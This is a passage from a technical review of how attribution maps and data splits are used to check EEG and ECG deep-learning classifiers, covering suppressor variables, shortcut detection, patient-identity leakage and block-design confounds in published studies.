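For LRP and integrated gradients, the voltage is a likely reason. Suppose a network measures the T wave and uses the R peak to find its place in the beat. Its gradient is 1 at the T wave and 0.3 at the R peak, and the voltage is 0.3 millivolts at the T wave and 1.5 at the R peak. The plain gradient ranks the T wave first, but gradient times input ranks the R peak first, with 0.45 against 0.3 for the T wave. The two methods measure different things, so neither ranking is wrong, but the gradient is the better guide to which wave the network is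 measuring.

Checking whether an attribution map highlights the right lead is harder than checking whether it highlights the right wave. Only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the other four can be calculated from them, so a network can measure a wave in lead II without using lead II. The attribution methods were generally more specific in the chest leads, especially V1 to V3.

Hutchinson and colleagues, who compared heartbeat pictures with and without a colour fill, trained networks to detect when the ventricles take dangerously long to recover after a beat, and tested them on recordings from people with epilepsy. They assessed the maps with different measures from the other two tests. Stability is the similarity between maps of the same beat after small disturbances. Faithfulness reflects how far the predicted risk falls when the researchers perturb the parts that the map marks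 as highly relevant. The table shows both measures for the network trained on coloured pictures, next to the results of the other two tests.

| Method | Simulated EEG (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal) | ECG wave heights (Wagner and colleagues) | Stability (Hutchinson and colleagues) | Faithfulness (same study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Finds the signal, fails randomisation | Passes | 0.70 | 0.63 |
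| DeepLift | Best overall | Not tested | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| LRP | Close behind DeepLift | Favours the R peak | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | Not tested | Favours the R peak | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| GradCAM | Good for location, poor for timing | Favours the R peak | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails randomisation | Not tested | 0.99 | 0.62 |

GradCAM's maps were almost perfectly stable but showed practically nothing about what would change the prediction. Stability alone is poor evidence that a map is correct, since a method that doesn't depend on much of the network can easily be stable.

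The faithfulness scores partly measure how confident the network was, because they rose and fell with the predicted risk, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. The network trained on coloured pictures had much higher faithfulness scores than its counterpart, but this advantage disappeared on the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, while its advantage in stability mostly remained.

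No method does well on every test in the table. The tests use different networks and different inputs (raw EEG, raw ECG and pictures of ECGs), and a method's score on one kind of data seems to predict its score on another only weakly. A researcher with a new network would probably do better to plant a signal in their own data and see which methods find it.

### A noise channel with high relevance

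Even a method that passes all of these tests can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two channels:

x_1 = s + d and x_2 = d

Here s is the signal that determines the label, and d is noise that has nothing to do with it. The best model subtracts one channel from the other:

f(x) = x_1 − x_2 = s

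Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 3. The inputs are then 4 and 3, and the output is 1. Gradient times input gives the first channel 4 · 1 = 4 and the second 3 · (−1) = −3. LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores. Occlusion does too, since the output falls from 1 to −3 without the first channel and rises from 1 to 4 without the second.

In absolute value, the second channel gets 3 of the 7 units of relevance, although that channel alone can't predict the label. If the noise were 30, the scores would be 31 and −30, so nearly all of the relevance would come from the noise. The plain gradient is (1, −1) in both cases, which makes the channels look equally important.

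Statisticians call a variable like x_2 a suppressor. Unlike a suppressor, a confound varies with the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounds. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), gradient methods and LRP have this problem because, for linear models, they reduce to the model's weights, and the best weight for a suppressor is not zero.

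In EEG, the obvious suppressor is an electrode near the eye. A forehead electrode records brain activity plus blinks, and a network can subtract the blinks using an electrode beside the eye, which records mostly blinks. A researcher would do much the same when cleaning the recording. The map will then show high relevance beside the eye, and someone looking for shortcuts would probably report one. Retraining the network without that electrode would seem to confirm the shortcut, because accuracy would fall when the blinks no longer cancelled.

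*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example. The normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, so a model diagnoses more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the output may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

A better check is to train a classifier on the suspected channels alone. A classifier given only x_2 would do no better than chance, while one given only a shortcut would still beat it. In the imagined-movement study, the finetuned networks beat chance with the ten suspected electrodes alone, so those electrodes can't all have been pure suppressors. Some may have been, and a single electrode can act as both a suppressor and a shortcut.

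### In defence of the maps

A defender of attribution methods can answer that the map is right because the model does use x_2. If that electrode came loose and recorded zero, the output would jump from 1 to 4, and anyone studying how the network could fail needs to know this. Wagner and colleagues require an attribution method to reflect the model's behaviour accurately, and by that standard +4 and −3 are good scores. Even *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, which criticises these methods, lists x_2 among the features that influence the model, separately from those related to the label.

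This answer seems correct, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. Someone looking for shortcuts needs to know both whether the network uses a channel and whether that channel predicts the label, and the map addresses only the first question.

Kindermans and other researchers tried to build the distinction into the method itself. Their PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate how strongly each input of a neuron varies with the neuron's output:

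a_i = cov(x_i, f) / var(f)

This is the covariance formula that Pahde and colleagues recommend for removing an artefact. In the two-channel model, f equals s, and the noise is independent of s, so a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 0. PatternAttribution multiplies these values by the weights, which gives 1 · 1 = 1 for the first channel and (−1) · 0 = 0 for the second, the suppressor. The map therefore does not show that a loose electrode on the second channel would ruin the output.

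Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, tried both methods on recordings from 88 young people, 40 of them autistic. The network had to identify which of four emotions was shown on the face the person was looking at. To compare five attribution methods, the researchers removed the parts of the input with the highest relevance, trained a new network on the rest and compared its accuracy with that after random removal. No method differed significantly from the random baselines at more than a few removal rates. The researchers recommended a variant of the plain gradient, largely because it is easy to implement.

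Removing features and retraining the model is a poor way to judge attribution methods that filter out suppressors. Accuracy also falls when a suppressor is removed, so a method scores higher if it highlights suppressors. The perturbation test on LaBraM has the same bias, because a method also scores higher there for highlighting any channel whose removal changes the output.

The most practical defence of attribution maps is that they only have to raise a suspicion. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for instance, confirmed their suspicion about the copyright tag by editing images. A researcher misled by a suppressor would lose some time, but the follow-up experiment should expose the mistake.

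### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, restate the suppressor argument in its current form. They argue that a method used to screen for shortcuts must highlight features associated with the label, and that popular methods also highlight features that are not. They then tested whether suppression is the main influence on the maps in practice, and found that a simpler factor matters more.

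They trained networks on three versions of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a shortcut. In another, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the shortcut version used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 on test pictures watermarked in the same proportions to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

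The maps barely reflected this. In all three cases, the watermarked area received about twice the relevance of an average pixel when the test picture had a watermark, and about the average when it didn't. Depending on the attribution method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relevance, while its role in training, as a shortcut or an uninformative mark, explained 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most relevance in networks trained without watermarks. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

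Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly show what is visually salient. When they recoded the pictures so that dark pixels had high values, adding a watermark lowered the relevance of its area instead of raising it for three of the five methods: one version of LRP, integrated gradients and the related method Gradient SHAP. For integrated gradients, this happened only in networks trained on pictures with watermarks. Kindermans and colleagues found something similar when they shifted pixel values.

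The conclusion is a little broad, because the tests used unsigned scores, default settings and a single type of network. Relevance was also slightly but consistently higher on the shortcut than on the uninformative watermark. The copyright tag finding still holds, since editing the pictures confirmed it. Without that step, relevance on the tag would have been weak evidence, because a network that ignored the tag might have produced a similar map.

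On a voltage trace, the counterpart of a bright watermark is a large deflection, such as an R peak or a blink. In Wagner and colleagues' test, LRP and integrated gradients tended to highlight the R peak, which fits this explanation. If the same holds for EEG, some maps with high relevance on the forehead may show only that blinks are large. This concern applies less to the imagined-movement maps than to most, because the LRP rule used at the input did not multiply by the voltage.

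### ECG maps that match the textbook

Researchers often defend an ECG network by showing that its attribution maps highlight the parts of the signal a cardiologist would examine. Bender and colleagues did this more thoroughly than most. They computed integrated gradients for 200 recordings each of atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block (a delay in activating the left ventricle) and healthy hearts from a Chinese database, then averaged them by lead and over the heartbeat. They repeated the analysis with the PTB-XL dataset.

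For both diseases, relevance scores differed most between patients and healthy people in lead V1, where cardiologists look for the small, rapid waves of atrial fibrillation and for a deep S wave in bundle branch block. Normal T waves in healthy recordings counted against bundle branch block, just as P waves counted against atrial fibrillation. The two databases gave similar results, although their patients and equipment differed.

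The signs of the relevance values make this result more convincing than relevance on the QRS complex alone, because a method that only highlighted large voltages would not be expected to count a small P wave against the diagnosis. This evidence appears mostly in the healthy recordings, as expected, because integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiply by the voltage. A missing P wave leaves a nearly flat stretch, which can get almost no relevance.

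Atrial fibrillation also makes the intervals between beats irregular, but this textbook sign is harder to find in the maps. The R peaks had high relevance, but Bender and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network used the shape of the peaks or the distance between them. They also found that integrated gradients and several versions of LRP gave different maps. In one example recording, two versions of LRP highlighted mainly the R peaks, while another highlighted mainly artefacts and the waves between the peaks. They preferred integrated gradients because its maps were the most distinct, but that doesn't show that they were the most accurate.

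Wagner and colleagues propose including such comparisons in an audit before a network goes into use. They averaged plain-gradient maps over the 100 recordings with the highest predicted probability for each diagnosis. For damage from an old infarction at the underside of the heart, relevance was concentrated on the Q wave, the dip before the R peak, in leads II, III, aVF and aVL. Q waves in the first three of these leads are part of the diagnostic criteria. The size of the deflection can't easily explain this match, because a Q wave is small and the plain gradient does not multiply by voltage.

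Agreement of this kind is good evidence against a crude failure, such as a diagnosis that rests mostly on noise at the start of a recording, but it can't rule out a shortcut that acts through the same waves. In the same audit, Wagner and colleagues used TCAV, the concept test described earlier, and found that the networks whose maps matched the textbook also used signs of age and sex. In the deeper network, the pattern typical of people over 75 raised the score for every disease they considered. In both networks, the pattern typical of women raised the score for a normal ECG. Age is a real risk factor, but a network could also use it as a shortcut in a collection where the patients are older than the controls. The beat maps didn't show the use of age because age has no wave of its own on the trace.

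Selecting the 100 clearest recordings also favours agreement, because a network is likely to use the textbook signs when they are pronounced but may rely on other cues when they are weak.

When Wagner and colleagues clustered the maps, they did unexpectedly find some faulty labels. The maps of recordings labelled as infarction of the front wall and septum formed two distinct groups. Women were overrepresented in one of them, especially with the simpler network, which on average gave these recordings a higher probability of being normal than of showing infarction. A closer look at ten of the women's recordings showed that they would count as normal variants today, although they had met the diagnostic standards of the time.

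### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Ordinary users may not be able to make such discoveries. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as flawed if adding a shortcut to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class paired with that shortcut, and as sound if it moved at most 10%.

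On hand X-rays with the tag, the flawed network's maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. The sound network ignored the tag, but its maps of the same X-rays still scored 0.46 to 0.61. The watermark experiment produced a similar false alarm, but the gap between flawed and sound networks seems larger here, perhaps because the flawed ones depended so heavily on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

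They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw attribution maps, TCAV scores or the most influential training pictures. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts.

People without explanations gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4, and people with attribution maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had the warning. Only people who had both TCAV scores and the warning gave it a median of 2, which amounts to rejecting it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools works for people who don't know what to look for. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep a flawed classifier out of use, but people with attribution maps and no warning gave the sound classifier a median of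 4, so the maps made them somewhat more doubtful about the flawed one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. Its subtitle is more positive, suggesting that some explanations "may be effective".

Adebayo and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to time series. One of their tests may underestimate how well attribution maps reveal shortcuts in EEG, because it used only pictures without the shortcut, whereas eye movements occur in almost every recording. But shortcuts are also harder to identify in EEG. Their participants could recognise a tag or a stripe once they noticed it, while a reader of a scalp map has to decide whether relevance at the temples comes from the eyes, a muscle or the brain.

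## Recognising the patient instead of the disease

An attribution map can show where an eye movement or a noisy lead appears in a recording, but it can't locate a patient's identity, which runs through the whole signal. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) exposed reliance on identity in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* by training the same network to detect Alzheimer's dementia under two data splits. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the test set contained people it had trained on, and 53.0%, about chance, when everyone in the test set was new. Most of the published studies they checked had used the first kind of split. Heartbeat classifiers have a similar problem. One study used saliency maps to investigate why they fail on new patients, but the maps don't really explain the failure.

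### One network under two splits

The recordings come from a memory clinic in California. Of the 98 people, 49 had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. The other 49 complained of memory problems, but specialists found no measurable impairment. Each group had 18 men and 31 women. The specialists made their diagnoses without looking at the EEG. Brookshire and colleagues cut five minutes of eyes-open resting EEG, recorded at 19 electrodes, into two-second segments.

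They copied the network unchanged from a published study of Parkinson's disease, because they wanted to compare splits rather than get the best possible score. They used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

Cutting five minutes of recording into two-second segments gives 150 segments per person. A segment-wise split puts about 135 of them in the training set and 15 in the test set, all with the same diagnosis. To classify a test segment correctly, the network only has to match it to one of the 98 people it trained on, or to the two seconds just before or after it.

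Accuracy nearly reached its maximum within the first 15 passes through the training data under the segment-wise split, but stayed low for all 70 passes under the subject-wise split, so stopping training earlier would not have helped.

The experiment shows that an accuracy of 99.8% under a segment-wise split is no evidence that an EEG contains a sign of Alzheimer's disease, since a network that is useless on new patients can reach it. The experiment doesn't rule out such a sign, because it used one untuned network and 98 people, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on new people runs from 43.1% to 64.8%.

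### Why the drop is smaller for seizures

In a second experiment, Brookshire and colleagues trained another published network to detect epileptic seizures in 1.5-second segments of EEG from 14 patients. Accuracy was 79.1% under a segment-wise split and 65.1% under a subject-wise split, a drop of 14 percentage points, compared with 47 for Alzheimer's disease.

The main reason is that every patient contributed to both classes, as with the fist movements in Del Pup and colleagues' comparison. Here each patient contributed equally to both, so recognising the patient doesn't reveal the class.

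A segment-wise split gives the network two other advantages. The 47 seizures lasted 47 minutes and 21 seconds in total, or about a minute each, which gives around 40 segments per seizure. Most of these segments end up in the training set, so the network has usually seen other moments of the seizure it is tested on. It can also learn what seizures look like in each patient, which doesn't help with a new patient.

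The score of 65.1% is clearly above chance, but seizures may not account for all of it. Brookshire and colleagues took the non-seizure data from the beginning of each patient's recordings, so the classes also differ in when they were recorded. A subject-wise split doesn't remove this difference.

### What a subject-wise split leaves in place

In the Alzheimer's experiment, the mean age was 73.9 years for the people with dementia and 63.9 for the others. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve with the reported spread, diagnosing dementia in everyone over 69 would be right about 70% of the time, without any EEG. A network that could estimate age from the EEG might do nearly as well on new people from the same clinic.

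This network got only 53.0%, so it evidently didn't learn to use age in a way that carries over to new people. The problem doesn't arise in some other datasets because their groups are similar in age. In the public dataset of 88 people that Del Pup and colleagues used for their dementia task, the patients with Alzheimer's disease averaged 66.4 years old and the healthy controls 67.9.

With a subject-wise split, information about the test subjects can also leak through the choice of when to stop training. Researchers usually stop when results on a separate validation set no longer improve. Many EEG studies use the same people for validation and the final test, so training stops at a point that favours the test results.

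Del Pup and colleagues measured the effect of using the test data to decide when to stop training. They tested on one person at a time, repeating the training until everyone had been left out once. On the three-class dementia data, one of their networks had a median score of 90.6% when the left-out person's data also determined when to stop, and about 52% when a different person's data did. Part of the reason is probably that each person has only one diagnosis. If the person left out has Alzheimer's, a network that happens to call nearly everything Alzheimer's at some point in its training will score very well if training stops there.

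With separate people for validation and test, the smallest of Del Pup and colleagues' four networks did best, with a median of about 63%. The networks misclassified almost all the segments from some people, which they point out would not happen with random guessing. They suggest that the networks had learned to classify people by their resemblance to particular people in the training set, which fails when a new patient happens to look like a healthy control.

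### How common the leak is

Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 studies, all published since 2018, that used deep learning to detect a neurological or psychiatric condition from EEG. Only 17 clearly used a subject-wise split, which keeps each person's data on one side. Another 39 used a segment-wise split, 3 used both kinds, and 4 were too unclear to classify. Of the eight studies of Alzheimer's disease, two used only a subject-wise split.

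The count of 39 may be slightly too high. Brookshire and colleagues assumed a segment-wise split if a paper described cutting recordings into segments but didn't mention people when describing the split. They also included studies that trained a separate network for each patient, although such a network may be meant only for that patient. But even if a few of the 39 were sound, most of the published scores would still be weak evidence of performance on new patients.

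Findings from schizophrenia research are similar. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, reviewed 95 papers and found that 41 had segments from the same person in both the training and test sets. In 34 papers, including some of those 41, the researchers had used all their data, including the test set, to choose EEG features for the classifier. With hundreds of features and a few dozen people, some features will separate patients from controls by chance, and this procedure selects them.

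The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% for evaluations with a leak and 86% for those without. These evaluations differ in many other ways, so Racz and Csukly also ran their own comparison on three public datasets. They tested an image-recognition network adapted to EEG, an ensemble of decision trees using hand-designed features, and REVE, a recent EEG foundation model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for the segment-wise split and then for the subject-wise split.

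| Dataset | People | Seconds of EEG per person | Adapted image network | Decision trees | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 60 | 85.3 / 81.3 | 95.4 / 82.3 | 96.4 / 83.5 |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 100 | 80.5 / 67.7 | 94.4 / 64.9 | 88.8 / 59.4 |
| RepOD | 28 | 720 | 86.3 / 58.1 | 97.5 / 64.7 | 98.3 / 73.1 |

The leak inflated nearly every score considerably, and pretraining on thousands of hours of EEG did not prevent this in the foundation model. For the image network, the inflation grew with recording length, which makes sense because longer recordings put more segments of each test person into the training set (about 11 five-second segments in MSU, but 130 in RepOD). The foundation model's inflation doesn't follow recording length exactly, so length can't be the whole explanation.

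Choosing features using all the data was less harmful. In a separate test with one set of features per person, it raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 points.

*The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 dementia studies that all used the same 88-person collection. The mean accuracy for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing was 90.8% across all studies and 82.1% in the group with the strictest testing. Deep networks had the highest scores overall, but under strict testing older methods did about as well. Even 82.1% may be somewhat high, because the strictest group includes studies that left out one person at a time for testing, and Del Pup and colleagues showed how much a deep network's score can rise if that person's data are also used to decide when to stop training.

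### Has practice changed?

Researchers write about the problem more than they used to. Racz and Csukly provide a checklist for future studies, and Del Pup and colleagues recommend specific splits for datasets of different sizes. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* mentions another re-evaluation, in which model performance on a group of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder fell markedly after a switch to a subject-wise split.

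It is harder to say whether newer studies are better. Racz and Csukly found no leak through the split in 41 of their 95 papers, a larger share than the 17 of 63 in the earlier survey, but the two surveys cover different diseases and methods, and both mix older and newer papers. Racz and Csukly took their papers from reviews published between 2023 and 2025, and none of the recent reviews they examined had considered leakage, which suggests that little has changed.

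The better recent studies keep test subjects out of the training set, but their test sets are small. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* (Ugail, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested five classifiers on a widely used public dataset of people with and without depression, repeating a subject-wise split ten times. The best classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 93.5%, and three deep networks reached 86.0% to 90.7%.

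Each test set contained only about seven patients and six controls. Misclassifying one more control lowers a classifier's accuracy on controls by about 17 points and its balanced accuracy by about 8. Differences of a few points between classifiers therefore mean very little in this study.

Ugail and colleagues also found that the dataset uses several names twice. For example, the folder of depressed patients and the folder of healthy people both contain a person called "S1", and a program that identifies people by name will treat the two as one person. Ugail and colleagues describe this as a form of leakage, but on its own it wouldn't put anyone's data on both sides of the split, since both people called S1 would be on the same side. It would do harm later, when researchers average the predictions for all of a person's segments, because they would be averaging over two people with opposite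 diagnoses. After the correction, the dataset had 56 usable participants.

Their scores are far above chance for new people, so a subject-wise split doesn't always make the accuracy collapse. The classifiers may have detected depression, or something else that differed between the groups. For example, the researchers pooled recordings made with open and closed eyes, and some participants had only one or the other. Closing the eyes changes the EEG strongly, so a classifier could have used this change if the mix of recordings differed between patients and controls.

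### Heartbeats from patients already seen

Heartbeat classification resembles seizure detection more than dementia diagnosis, because most patients contribute both normal and abnormal beats. But a half-hour recording contains around 2,000 beats, many of them almost identical. If researchers shuffle the beats before splitting them, nearly every test beat will have close copies in the training set.

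Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, explain how a standard split for testing on new patients came about. The American standard that defines the five classes of beat doesn't specify how to divide the patients, so De Chazal and colleagues proposed a fixed division of the MIT-BIH recordings. They left out the four recordings with paced beats and divided the other 44 equally into a training set and a test set, each with about 50,000 beats. They first split the recordings by odd and even number, then swapped some to give both sets a similar mix of beats.

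Even this division has a small leak, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same patient, but one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. The depression data had the reverse mistake, where two people shared a name, which does not put the same person in both sets.

Of the 122 studies that Silva and colleagues reviewed, 96 used the MIT-BIH database and 37 tested on new patients. The sample doesn't represent the whole field, because they chose 100 of the studies for their citation counts and 22 for using low-power hardware. But it does show what kind of work has been influential. The reviewed studies that didn't keep training and test patients separate were generally cited more than those that did.

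The number 37 may be a little low. The review lists a well-known network by Hannun and colleagues, trained on recordings from 53,549 patients, as not following the inter-patient rule, but also describes that network's test set as independent.

A few studies report scores both for patients in the training data and for new patients. One convolutional network in the review had an accuracy of 99.5% on patients in its training data and 88.3% on new ones. For another type of network, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.1%.

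In the standard test set, 89.0% of the beats are normal, so a program that called every beat normal would be more accurate than the first of these networks, which scored 88.3%. The network's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is more informative. It fell from 98.8% to 48.3% on new patients. Not every classifier does this badly, and some studies that the review lists as inter-patient report accuracies above 99%.

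Testing on known patients is sometimes appropriate. One study in the review trained its networks on a general collection plus five minutes of ECG from the patient who would wear the device. This is the right test if someone will label those five minutes for every new user and the test beats come from later in the recording. Silva and colleagues mainly object that the study compared its results with those of classifiers that had never seen the test patients. Brookshire and colleagues consider such personal classifiers impractical for seizures, because every patient would first need a large set of labelled recordings.

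### Nearly the same map for normal and premature beats

Jones and colleagues used saliency maps to investigate why a heartbeat classifier fails on new patients. They trained a convolutional network on MIT-BIH beats from eight classes. First they shuffled all the beats and held out a quarter for testing. Then they retrained the network without five of the patients and tested it on those five.

Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 90.9%. The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of the true cases that the classifier finds:

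F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the classes, it fell much further, from 0.851 to 0.359. But 0.359 is misleadingly low, because the five test patients had no beats in four of the eight classes and the average counts each missing class as zero. The average over the four classes that did occur is 0.72, compared with 0.92 for the same classes in known patients. Most of the remaining drop comes from a single class.

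| Type of beat | F1, known patients | F1, new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Paced | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Premature, from the ventricles | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Premature, from the atria | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The network found 97% of the atrial premature beats in known patients and 32% in new ones. In new patients, only 6% of the beats it labelled as atrial premature really were.

To look for the cause, Jones and colleagues divided each saliency map into 0.1-second steps and took the median over all the beats in each class. The maps for normal and atrial premature beats were nearly identical, with relevance on the QRS complex and the end of the segment but not on the T wave. For paced beats, which the network also recognised in new patients, the map highlighted the R peaks in both leads. Jones and colleagues suggest that the similarity between the first two maps could explain the poor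 result for atrial premature beats.

This explanation has a serious weakness. The maps come from the network that Jones and colleagues tested on known patients, which found 97% of the atrial premature beats. The similarity between the two classes' maps evidently didn't stop it from telling them apart. They don't show class maps for the network that failed on new patients.

Two classes should also have similar maps if the network uses the same part of the signal to separate them. Suppose a network gives a beat the score z for "atrial premature" and −z for "normal". The gradients of the two scores then differ only in sign. If the maps drop the signs, as saliency maps often do, they are identical for every beat, even if the network never makes an error.

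A more likely cause is that "premature" is relative to the patient. An atrial premature beat often has an ordinary QRS complex and stands out mainly because it comes early. A beat that comes 0.7 seconds after the previous one is early for someone whose heart usually beats once a second, but normal for someone whose usual interval is 0.7 seconds. A network that gets one beat at a time can determine whether a beat is early for a known patient if it recognises whose beat it is and has learned that person's usual rhythm, but it can't do this for a new patient.

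One network in Silva and colleagues' review fits this explanation. It takes the normalised intervals between beats as an additional input, and in new patients it detects 85% of the abnormal beats that start above the ventricles. But it differs from Jones and colleagues' network in many other ways. A fairer test would be to give Jones and colleagues' network the same additional input and leave everything else unchanged.

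The map for ventricular escape beats, late beats that start in the ventricles when the normal impulse fails to arrive, may come closer to revealing a shortcut based on the patient's identity. It highlighted little of the QRS complex in the first lead but highlighted it strongly in the second. Most of these beats come from one patient, so the network could have learned to recognise that patient, or the noise in that recording, instead of the type of beat. Jones and colleagues mention noise as a possible explanation but couldn't test it, because none of the five patients they held out had any ventricular escape beats.

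### How much a heartbeat reveals about its owner

People are easy to identify from their ECGs, and some researchers want to use ECGs in place of passwords. *EDITH* (Ibtehaz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) trained a small convolutional network to identify people from a single heartbeat. The input is about half a second of signal from one channel, rescaled so that the network can't use the overall height of the trace. On the MIT-BIH database, the network picked the correct patient out of 47 98.2% of the time. With a majority vote over six beats, it was always right.

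The training and test beats came from the same recordings, so some of this accuracy may be due to electrode position or noise on that day. Heartbeats identify people less accurately across sessions. On a dataset of 90 people, accuracy was 96.2% when Ibtehaz and colleagues mixed the sessions and about 92% when they trained on one session and tested on another. On a more difficult dataset, with signals recorded from the fingers over several days, accuracy across sessions was only 72% to 74%.

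The lower numbers matter for replacing passwords, but 98.2% is the relevant one for a heartbeat classifier tested on known patients, because its training and test beats also come from the same recording. Either the patient's heart or the way someone attached the electrodes can serve as the shortcut.

Patients in the MIT-BIH database have many kinds of rhythm disorder, some of which change the shape of nearly every beat. A network that identifies a patient with one of these disorders may do so partly by the signs of the disease.

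### Can an attribution map show that a network recognises people?

The waves that identify a person are largely the ones that cardiologists use for diagnosis. Ibtehaz and colleagues computed saliency maps for three people and found the relevance on the Q, R and S waves, which make up the QRS complex. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying individual-specific cardiogram signatures* (2025) ranked hand-designed features by their importance for telling people apart. Features from the QRS complex ranked highest, and the height of the T wave also contributed. Many older identification methods used only the QRS complex, according to *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023).

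A map that highlights the QRS complex therefore doesn't show whether the network has learned to detect the disease or to recognise the patients. Suppose a disease makes the R peak taller, and the training set has three patients with R peaks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 millivolts. The second and third patients have the disease. One network learns to classify any peak above 1.2 millivolts as disease. Another memorises the three patients and gives each new beat the diagnosis of the patient with the closest R peak. Both networks classify these three patients correctly using only the R peak, so both maps highlight only that peak.

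In this example, the second network does well on most new patients, because the most similar training patient usually has the same diagnosis. But if a fourth training patient is healthy with an R peak of 2.2 millivolts, for instance because a thin chest wall raises the voltage, the network will memorise that case too. It will then classify a new patient with 2.1 millivolts as healthy, and the map will still highlight only the R peak.

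Attribution maps are even less useful here for EEG. Lin and colleagues found a strong trace of personal identity in foundation models, but identity isn't tied to any particular electrode. If a diagnostic network recognises people, its map could therefore highlight any part of the scalp, including areas where a neurologist would expect signs of the disease.

Comparing maps across patients might help a little. A network that applies the same rule to everyone with a disease should produce maps that have something in common. If the maps instead form a separate cluster for each patient, the network may have learned a separate rule for each. Researchers could look for such clusters with spectral relevance analysis, the clustering method that Pahde and colleagues used on the planted noise. But the result would be ambiguous, because patients' waveforms differ, and most attribution methods would produce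 different maps for them even if the rule were the same.

A more direct check, which doesn't need maps, is to assign the diagnoses to people at random and retrain the network with a segment-wise split. Each person keeps one label, but the labels have nothing to do with the disease. A network that can only detect the disease should then score about 50% on average over many random assignments, while one that recognises people or matches neighbouring segments will still score close to 100%. This measures what a network can learn from the leak, but the original network may have used the disease as well. Finding out how much of its score survives without the leak still requires testing it on people who were not in the training data.

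## Recognising the recording block instead of the image seen

A network can recognise when a segment was recorded as well as whose it is. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy where chance is 2.5%. But they had shown all the pictures of each kind in a row, so each class had its own stretch of the recording, and the network could identify the class from slow changes in the signal. When other researchers mixed the classes, accuracy fell to chance, and a later experiment with 40,000 mixed pictures reached only 5.1%. Members of the original group also published maps of the scalp regions and picture details that influenced a network trained on the disputed data. The maps looked plausible and did not reveal the problem.

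### One block for each class

Spampinato and colleagues recorded 128 channels of EEG from six people, who each looked at the same 2,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes such as pandas, pianos and pizzas. They used a block design, showing all the photographs of one class in a row before starting the next. Each photograph stayed on the screen for half a second, so a class took 25 seconds, and a ten-second black screen separated the classes.

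The network was an LSTM, which reads a signal step by step. It trained on the EEG recordings for 80% of the photographs, with 10% kept for validation and 10% for the final test. The test photographs were new to it, but most of the other photographs shown in the same 25 seconds were in the training set.

Brain researchers have good reasons to use blocks. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020) points out that people respond more consistently when similar pictures follow one another, which makes the response easier to separate from noise. Blocks become a problem when a class has only one block and that block supplies both the training and the test data.

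### How slow drift gives the class away

Suppose the voltage in one channel rises by 0.1 microvolts per second. During the first class's block it goes from 0 to 2.5 microvolts, and during the second's from 3.5 to 6.0. A model can then assign a test segment at 4.7 microvolts to the second class from that level alone. Real drift goes up and down, so one channel may return to an earlier level, but 128 channels rarely return to the same combination of levels.

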